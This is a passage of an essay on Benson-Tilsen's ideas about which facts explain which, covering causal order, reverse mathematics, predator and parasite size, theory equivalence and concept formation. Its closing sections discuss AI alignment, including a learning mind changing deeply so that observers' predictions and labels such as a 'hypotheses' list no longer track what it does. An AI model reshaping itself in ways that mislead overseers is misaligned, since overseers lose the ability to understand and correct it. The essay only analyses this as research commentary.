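Under the first theory, slips become more common and the chance of rain doesn't change. Under the second, rain becomes more common and the rate of slips doesn't change. Just seeing a wet sidewalk would not distinguish the theories, because under all three the chance of rain is then 0.79 and the chance of a slip is 0.50. The water must also have no other connection with rain or slipping. Someone who threw it only when clouds gathered, or who put soap in it, could be misled.

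An added cause can settle the order even if nobody intervenes. Suppose a sprinkler runs on 10% of days, regardless of the weather, and always wets the sidewalk. In the 1,000 days above, it accounts for all 70 wet days without rain and runs on 30 of the 270 wet days with rain. Overall, rain is equally common whether or not the sprinkler runs. Among wet days, however, it rains on only 30 of the 100 when the sprinkler runs and on all 240 when it does not.

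We should expect this pattern if rain and the sprinkler are separate causes of wetness. On a wet day when one is absent, the other must be the cause. If wetness caused rain, it would rain more often on sprinkler days, and it does not. By contrast, people slip on 50% of sprinkler days and about 21% of other days, but on wet days the sprinkler makes no difference. So wetness causes slipping, and the whole order is Rain → Wet → Slip.

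This reasoning assumes that no hidden factor causes two of the variables. For instance, a weather front might bring both rain and condensation, so rain and wetness would be correlated even if the rain never reached the sidewalk. We could still infer from the pattern that wetness causes slipping and does not cause rain, but we could not infer that rain causes wetness.

The reasoning also assumes that no independence is accidental. If rain wets the sidewalk but also keeps a gardener from watering it, the two effects could cancel exactly, and rain and wetness would appear unrelated. Finally, it assumes that the causes do not form a loop, which is false for some of Benson-Tilsen's own examples, such as a wave that grows because it catches the wind.

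### Is the order found or chosen?

These assumptions, and the choice of a base theory, further support Gijsbers's view that the direction of explanation depends on a setting someone chose. Logicians use RCA₀ by convention, because it assumes so little, as *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (2025) acknowledges. They have also changed the base theory over time. Harvey Friedman, who founded the subject in the 1970s, began with one that included full induction and soon showed that a weaker one gave the same equivalences. *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem* (2026) describes a still weaker theory, RCA₀*, due to Simpson and Smith.

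Strengthening or weakening RCA₀ can erase the order between the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and the completeness theorem but cannot reverse it, because whatever follows from some axioms still follows when we add more. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem implies the completeness theorem over RCA₀, so it also does so over every stronger theory. The completeness theorem does not imply the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem over RCA₀, so it cannot do so over any weaker theory.

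A base theory can also drop one assumption and add another. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, discusses one such case. The intermediate value theorem, which states that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 equals zero somewhere in between, follows from RCA₀ alone. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous map of a square into itself leaves some point where it was, is equivalent to weak König's lemma, so RCA₀ alone does not prove it. In the constructive mathematics of Errett Bishop, where a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it, the two theorems are equivalent.

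The difference comes from what each system allows without an added axiom. Suppose we have two endless sequences of 0s and 1s and know that at most one of them contains a 1. In ordinary logic it follows that one of the sequences contains no 1s. Bishop's logic requires a way to tell which one, and checking finitely many terms may not provide it. Both theorems are equivalent to the principle that we can always tell. Bishop does allow an endless series of choices, so anyone who can make each decision can also follow an endless path through a tree. RCA₀ allows each single decision but needs an added axiom for the endless series.

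Kawai also works in a weaker theory contained in both systems, and the order still holds there. Brouwer's theorem is still equivalent to weak König's lemma, and it implies the intermediate value theorem. The converse fails even in RCA₀, which is stronger, so it fails in this theory too. The order disappears when Bishop's additional assumptions are added.

Using only what two base theories have in common will not always work. If A implies B in one theory and B implies A in the other, their common part may contain neither implication. Weakening the base theory further removes more implications, until only those that hold by logic alone are left, so someone has to decide how weak to make it.

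People must also decide how to state a theorem in the new setting. For example, "the real numbers are uncountable" can mean that no list contains them all. This follows from RCA₀, because a program can compute a missing number from any list. The statement can also mean that no function gives a different whole number to each real number between 0 and 1. According to *Coding is non-robust* (2026), this version does not follow even from a theory far stronger than ACA₀. Ordinary mathematicians treat the two versions as interchangeable, since such a function would let them list the real numbers. But making the list requires determining, for each whole number, whether the function gives it to any real number, and the theory does not guarantee an answer in usable form.

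The completeness theorem also has more than one version. Simpson derives one from RCA₀ alone, for sets of sentences that contain all their consequences. A program can consult such a set to check whether adding another sentence would cause a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need weak König's lemma. Benson-Tilsen's example is correct only for the version that doesn't require the set to contain all its consequences.

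These cases partly explain how statements get their new meanings, which Benson-Tilsen did not explain. Mathematicians choose a formulation, and the axioms then determine what it implies. The results do not look arbitrary, because Simpson finds that theorems from analysis, algebra and logic repeatedly fall at the same five levels, of which RCA₀, WKL₀ and ACA₀ are the lowest.

The pattern has exceptions, such as Ramsey's theorem for pairs: however we colour the pairs of whole numbers with finitely many colours, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. It follows from ACA₀ but not from WKL₀, and Jiayi Liu proved in 2012 that it does not imply weak König's lemma either. A common explanation of the five levels is that small changes to their axioms make no difference, but Damir Dzhafarov, in the conference abstract *Weak König's lemma is not all that robust*, reports results that complicate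 this for WKL₀. Such exceptions mean that some theorems have no order between them, but there can still be a real order among others.

The causal case supports realism more firmly than the axiom case does. People choose which variables to record and which assumptions to make, but not how often it rains after they throw the water. They also don't choose what follows from RCA₀, but RCA₀ is only one base theory, and a one-way implication between two theorems doesn't settle which explains the other.

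Benson-Tilsen notes that dropping an assumption can be ambiguous. He asks how one would drop the assumption that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", and answers that it is "possible but weird". One way is to follow everyday speech, in which "she took off her shoes and got into the bath" describes a different event from "she got into the bath and took off her shoes". In 1958 Joachim Lambek devised a logic for grammar in which the order of the parts matters. But a logic can contain both an ordered "and" and the usual one, and someone must then specify which one the old theorems were about.

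## Species, theories and growing minds

Causes in nature often form loops, as when a wave catches the wind, grows, and so catches more of it. Benson-Tilsen also describes a parasite that evolves chemical defences, including a certain protein, against the immune system of one host species. The defences make that host a better home than others, so the parasite evolves to swim to the top of the lake, where the host lives. It then lives in that host more often, which favours still better defences, so each trait is a cause of the other.

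Following a loop through time makes it less mysterious. The height of the wave at one moment affects how hard the wind pushes at the next, and that push then affects the height. Each step runs one way, although neither height nor push is the cause overall. There may also be an order to how the loop begins. Benson-Tilsen asks whether perfectly uniform wind over perfectly flat water would make waves at all, and what would break the symmetry. Real wind is gusty and presses harder on some patches of water than on others, so it can raise the first ripples before there are any waves for it to push.

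For the parasite, he suggests looking at related species and the past. If several of its relatives make an early form of the protein but live on the lake bed, the protein probably came before the swimming. This would show which trait came first, but not which one keeps the other in place today.

### Lions, worms and mosquitoes

*The Lion and the Worm* applies the question to natural enemies, living things that feed on other living things. A typical predator is larger and less numerous than its prey, kills it and eats all of it. A typical parasite is much smaller and more numerous than its host, feeds gradually and leaves the host alive. Benson-Tilsen tries to find the traits that explain the rest, and soon contradicts himself. He suggests that predators eat the whole animal because they have already killed it, but also that they kill it because they need to eat so much of it. He also suggests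 that they are lethal because they are large, then that they may be large in order to be lethal.

He concludes that he has mixed up different kinds of "because": what a large body makes possible, what it needs, and what evolution favoured. Some of the links are not causal. He remarks in the 2022 essay that eating an animal completely more or less implies that it dies. The reverse does not hold, since a predator can kill an animal and leave half of it.

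Mosquitoes cast doubt on size as the underlying trait, though it had looked like the best candidate. Benson-Tilsen lists 17 contrasts between parasites and predators, and mosquitoes match parasites in 10 and predators in 7. They are tiny, take only blood and carry chemicals that stop it clotting. But they also have eyes, fly quickly to their victims, live away from them and bite more than one. The last two traits make them predators under two standard definitions. He had argued that small enemies keep to one host because one is enough to feed them, but a mosquito moves on even though one person has more than enough blood for it.

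Benson-Tilsen looks for an explanation instead of just accepting that the two categories overlap, because so many features rarely cluster together for no reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games need not share any one feature, just as members of a family may resemble one another in different ways. But family members resemble one another because they share ancestors. Benson-Tilsen therefore stops asking which trait in the list explains the others, and asks why so few natural enemies are of middling size.

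### Sneaking and disabling

His answer is the Sneak/Disable hypothesis. An animal that notices an enemy feeding on it will usually flee or fight. The enemy can either go unnoticed, as a tick does, or disable the animal, as a lion does. Disabling includes killing, paralysing, holding down and trapping in a web. Feeding fails if the animal notices the enemy and the enemy then loses the fight, so the chance of failure is the chance of being noticed multiplied by the chance of losing once noticed.

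In the simplest version, the first chance rises steadily with size and the second falls steadily:

| Relative size, from smallest (0) to largest (1) | Chance of being noticed | Chance of losing if noticed | Chance that feeding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two smooth trends therefore put the worst size in the middle. But a 25% failure rate is hardly enough to rule out a way of life, since three meals in four would still succeed. Benson-Tilsen admits that the straight lines are unrealistic, and thinks the chance of being noticed rises sharply over a narrow range of sizes. If prey notice 90% of the enemies of some middling size, and those enemies lose 90% of the fights, feeding fails 81% of the time. Even a 25% failure rate leaves an enemy only a 6% chance of getting ten meals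 in a row, which matters if it needs all ten and any failure kills it.

The hypothesis classifies mosquitoes as Sneaks, even though they have eyes and many victims. It predicts that the largest Sneaks must work hardest at stealth. Worms inside the body make no effort to hide from their host's eyes, while vampire bats feed at night, approach cautiously and make thin cuts that their prey hardly seem to feel.

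The evidence for a gap in size is stronger for predators than for parasites. For predators, Benson-Tilsen uses graphs from "Body sizes of animal predators and animal prey in food webs". With few exceptions, the predators are at least a tenth of the size of their prey, and most are larger. For parasites, he only guesses that they are nearly always more than 500 times lighter than the host when they first meet it, and he marks the guess as needing a citation. He checks it against one of the harder cases, an unfed adult tick and a white-footed mouse. The tick weighs less than 10 milligrams and the mouse about 20 grams, so the mouse is some 2,000 times heavier.

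Vampire bats, which he treats as the great exception, are not exceptional in relative size when they feed on cattle. A common vampire bat weighs about 35 grams, so a 500-kilogram cow is roughly 14,000 times heavier. The bat falls into the gap only with small prey, such as a 2-kilogram hen, which is less than 60 times heavier. The bat still needs more stealth on a cow than the tick does on a mouse, so relative size alone can't determine what prey will notice.

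The gap also depends on what counts as one enemy. A swarm of ants can eat a crab 1,000 times heavier than any single ant, and wild dogs hunting together can kill a buffalo about 25 times the weight of one dog. Benson-Tilsen counts the swarm or the pack as a single enemy. This choice isn't arbitrary, because the buffalo has to fight the whole pack.

### Prey that cannot fight back

If the gap exists because prey flee and fight, it should disappear where they do neither. Benson-Tilsen therefore widens the domain from animals to plants and finds, as the hypothesis predicts, that creatures of every size feed on trees, from fungi and nematode worms through beetles, caterpillars, mice and squirrels up to giraffes. But unlike throwing water on a sidewalk, moving from animals to plants changes many things at once. For example, a tree can lose a large share of its leaves and keep growing, so even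 a big animal can feed on it without killing it.

Comparing animal species would be better. Benson-Tilsen predicts a wider gap for social primates, which pick parasites off one another, than for animals that don't groom. He also notes that a positive result might mislead, since some species may groom because they already carried more parasites.

Fish worry him more. Many seem unable to defend themselves, and lampreys drink the blood of paddlefish that weigh about 150 times as much as they do. If fish are defenceless, they should have many more medium-sized enemies, and if they are not, lampreys are hard to explain. He has also read somewhere that small invertebrates have relatively large parasites on their skin, although many insects can defend themselves, and he leaves both problems open.

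The cookiecutter shark, which he does not mention, suggests a missing qualification, which is that the hypothesis works best where feeding takes long enough for the prey to respond. The shark is about half a metre long and bites plugs of flesh out of tuna and dolphins, then leaves. Its victims surely notice, and it doesn't disable them.

Benson-Tilsen considers a rival explanation that again involves a loop. An enemy that gets better at finding prey eats more often, its body adapts to frequent meals, and finding prey then matters even more. Such a loop could separate species into those that feed on many animals and those that feed on one. He is wary of this explanation because almost any trait might reinforce itself, and he doesn't know how to tell when a loop would produce two separate groups rather than a smooth range. The Sneak/Disable hypothesis at least predicts where the gap should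 disappear.

Widening the domain to curved surfaces separated the circle's four original conditions and showed that some imply others. With natural enemies, the wider comparison instead points to a cause that was not on the list of traits, the behaviour of the prey. If the hypothesis is right, many of the listed traits go together because each depends on size, and prey behaviour keeps sizes apart.

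### Theories that make the same predictions

The 2022 essay extends the idea to scientific theories. One could patch Aristotle's theory of motion until it agreed with Galileo's about every ordinary object that falls, flies or collides. Benson-Tilsen says the two would still not be equivalent "as mental objects", because someone who thought in Galileo's way would adapt more easily to electromagnetism.

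He does not work this out, but a simple example may show what he means. Aristotle thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the air pushes it. We could save this theory by supposing that the air always pushes exactly as hard as the stone's observed motion requires. But the patched theory would need something other than air to push a beam of electrons through a glass tube with almost no air in it. A follower of Galileo already expects moving things to keep moving unless something interferes, and only has to ask what bends the beam.

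The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar point in his 1965 Nobel lecture. He said that two theories with identical predictions may be scientifically indistinguishable but differ psychologically for someone trying to go beyond them, because they suggest different changes. He had experienced this himself after he and John Wheeler rewrote the classical theory of electricity so that charges act on one another directly, with no field between them. The usual method of turning a classical theory into a quantum one did not work on this version, and his search for another led him to a new formulation of quantum mechanics.

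One could object to "psychologically" that the difference lies in the physicist and not in the theory. The philosopher Diego Arana offers a way to place it in the theory. He argues that judgments of equivalence should take account of a theory's "expansion potential", its capacity to fit into broader theories. The form of a theory's statements limits how people can use them, and so limits what the theory could come to represent. On this view, the patched theory and Galileo's differ even if nobody ever discovers electricity. One can still ask which broader theories count, much as Gijsbers asked which domain a mathematician should vary an object over.

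A later dialogue, *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, gives a sharper example. One of the two speakers points out that someone could build a detailed physical simulation that predicts everything a calculator does without knowing that the calculator adds. (They would need to know addition to program the simulation, but not to explain the calculator.) For that one calculator, the simulation predicts at least as well as the concept of addition does. But the concept also applies to an abacus, for which the simulation is useless.

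### Kuhn and the two meanings of "faster"

A reader compared the essay with Thomas Kuhn's "A Function for Thought Experiments", which discusses how people come to separate ideas they had run together. The reader suggested that considering more possibilities helps people find the boundaries of their concepts. Benson-Tilsen liked the connection.

One of Kuhn's cases, from Galileo, fits even better than the water glasses. Suppose one ball drops 5 metres, and another slides without friction down a ramp 10 metres long from the same height. The first takes about 1 second and the second about 2, so both average 5 metres per second and neither seems faster. But in the first second the dropped ball covers 5 metres and the sliding ball only 2.5, so the dropped ball seems faster. For objects moving at steady speeds, these two ways of judging speed always agree, so nobody needs to choose between them.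 They can disagree once the domain includes objects that speed up. Kuhn thought Aristotle's idea of speed had combined the two.

As with the water glasses, the distinction was there before anyone drew it, but that doesn't make either measure of speed more basic.

### Making a concept explicit

Benson-Tilsen later wrote a series of essays on how minds acquire new ideas. Their themes are close to those of the 2022 essay, but their arguments do not use it, so reading them as a continuation is an interpretation. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (2022), which he completed six weeks after that essay, lists reverse mathematics among the ways of comparing structures. It also introduces his word "element" for anything that helps make up a mind, such as a concept, skill or goal.

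In *Explicitness* (2023), he calls an element explicit when it is available to relate to other elements whenever that would be suitable. His main example is the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Bertrand Russell illustrated when the axiom is needed with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. One can always take the left shoe, but no such rule works for pairs of identical socks. Georg Cantor and others made infinitely many arbitrary choices in proofs without noticing that they were assuming anything, until Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom in 1904.

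Only then could mathematicians ask which theorems depend on it. This fills a gap in the 2022 essay's method, since nobody can deliberately drop an assumption they have not noticed.

His other example is group theory, which had two main sources. Évariste Galois studied the ways of rearranging the solutions of an equation that preserve the algebraic relations between them. Felix Klein studied the transformations of a space that preserve its geometry. The equation x³=2 and the equilateral triangle show what the two have in common. The equation has three complex solutions, and all six ways of rearranging them preserve their algebraic relations. The triangle has six symmetries, three rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and three reflections, which rearrange its corners in all six possible ways. The rearrangements combine by the same rules in both cases, so anything proved from those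 rules alone applies to both.

Benson-Tilsen stresses that this kind of abstraction adds content. Someone who knew only about equations would miss the link with triangles, even if they made no mistakes about equations.

It can be hard to say when a concept first existed. In an online comment, Benson-Tilsen reconsiders his proposal to remove everything related to angular momentum from an AI's training data and see whether the AI could come up with the idea. He now thinks the experiment was badly specified. Modern definitions of angular momentum use the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors, but physicists worked on angular momentum in detail before anyone had properly developed the cross product. It is therefore unclear whether the researchers should remove the cross product too. He concludes that most concepts are "smeared out in intellectual history", and gives the axiom of choice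 as another example.

He calls an element provisional when it is right to treat it as open to revision. Even a concept that works well can be provisional, as the concept of a function shows. Many eighteenth-century mathematicians thought of a function as a formula. In the cases they first considered, the rules that assigned one value to each number also had formulas. Then they tried to describe a plucked string, which can start with a sharp corner that no single formula of the usual kind seemed to fit. Mathematicians eventually counted any rule that assigns one value to each number as a function, whether or not it has a formula. They kept much of the old idea, including that one function can be applied to the result of another.

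### Predicting a mind that keeps learning

In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen draws a consequence for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He considers a mind that comes to understand much that humans don't. An observer may understand an element of that mind by having a similar element and letting it work in a similar setting. For instance, one person can often predict how another will act on a goal by imagining having it, provided the rest of their minds are similar enough. As the mind learns, the setting in which a goal works changes, and the same goal may lead to different behaviour.

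This can happen even if the element itself doesn't change. Benson-Tilsen compares it to code that calls a function written elsewhere. If a programmer changes the function, the calling code behaves differently, even though nobody has edited it. Similarly, an agent that adopts a new method of making decisions may pursue an old goal by very different means. The observer may not notice the change, and so may remain confident in a prediction that no longer holds.

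The comparison with the 2022 essay is limited here because a mind changes as it learns. Curved surfaces reveal which properties of a circle depended on the flatness of the plane, and those dependencies existed all along. But some of what the observer later discovers about a mind may be new, like the behaviour of the code after someone changes the function, and no earlier study of the element would have found it.

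Benson-Tilsen recognises that an observer can sometimes predict what a mind will achieve without following every change in it. We can predict that a perfect chess program will win from any winning position, even if we don't know which moves it will make. Garry Kasparov might revise his view of a position many times during a game, and we could still expect him to beat an ordinary player. If an agent wanted only one thing, we could expect it to use whatever it learned to get that thing. But it is hard to know that such a description will stay true, because whatever makes the agent pursue its goal is also part of its mind, and a powerful mind may have reasons to change that part.

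He puts this more strongly in a 2024 post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*. He argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this source changes the mind so deeply that its concepts, and even its basic design, will not last unless something makes them last. After a deep change, a program might still have a list labelled "hypotheses" but store the ideas it was really testing somewhere else, so anyone who relied on the label would be studying the wrong thing. Replacing one belief with another is not a deep change in his sense if the rules for updating beliefs stay the same.

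Some commenters on the post had doubts. One found the steps about deep change too unclear to assess. Another doubted that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. A third thought humans might keep control of how an AI updates its goals and beliefs, which would avoid the problem if they succeeded. Benson-Tilsen replied to the second that he thinks deep change is very likely to happen fairly soon, but that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would probably become stable in some important ways. His examples show how an observer's understanding can fail, but not how often or how quickly it would.

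In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), he still refers readers to the 2023 essay for the main challenges of alignment, though he warns that they may not find it very useful. He advises them to ask the largest questions early and to treat their answers as provisional, because researchers miss a whole space of possibilities while they hold a wrong assumption.
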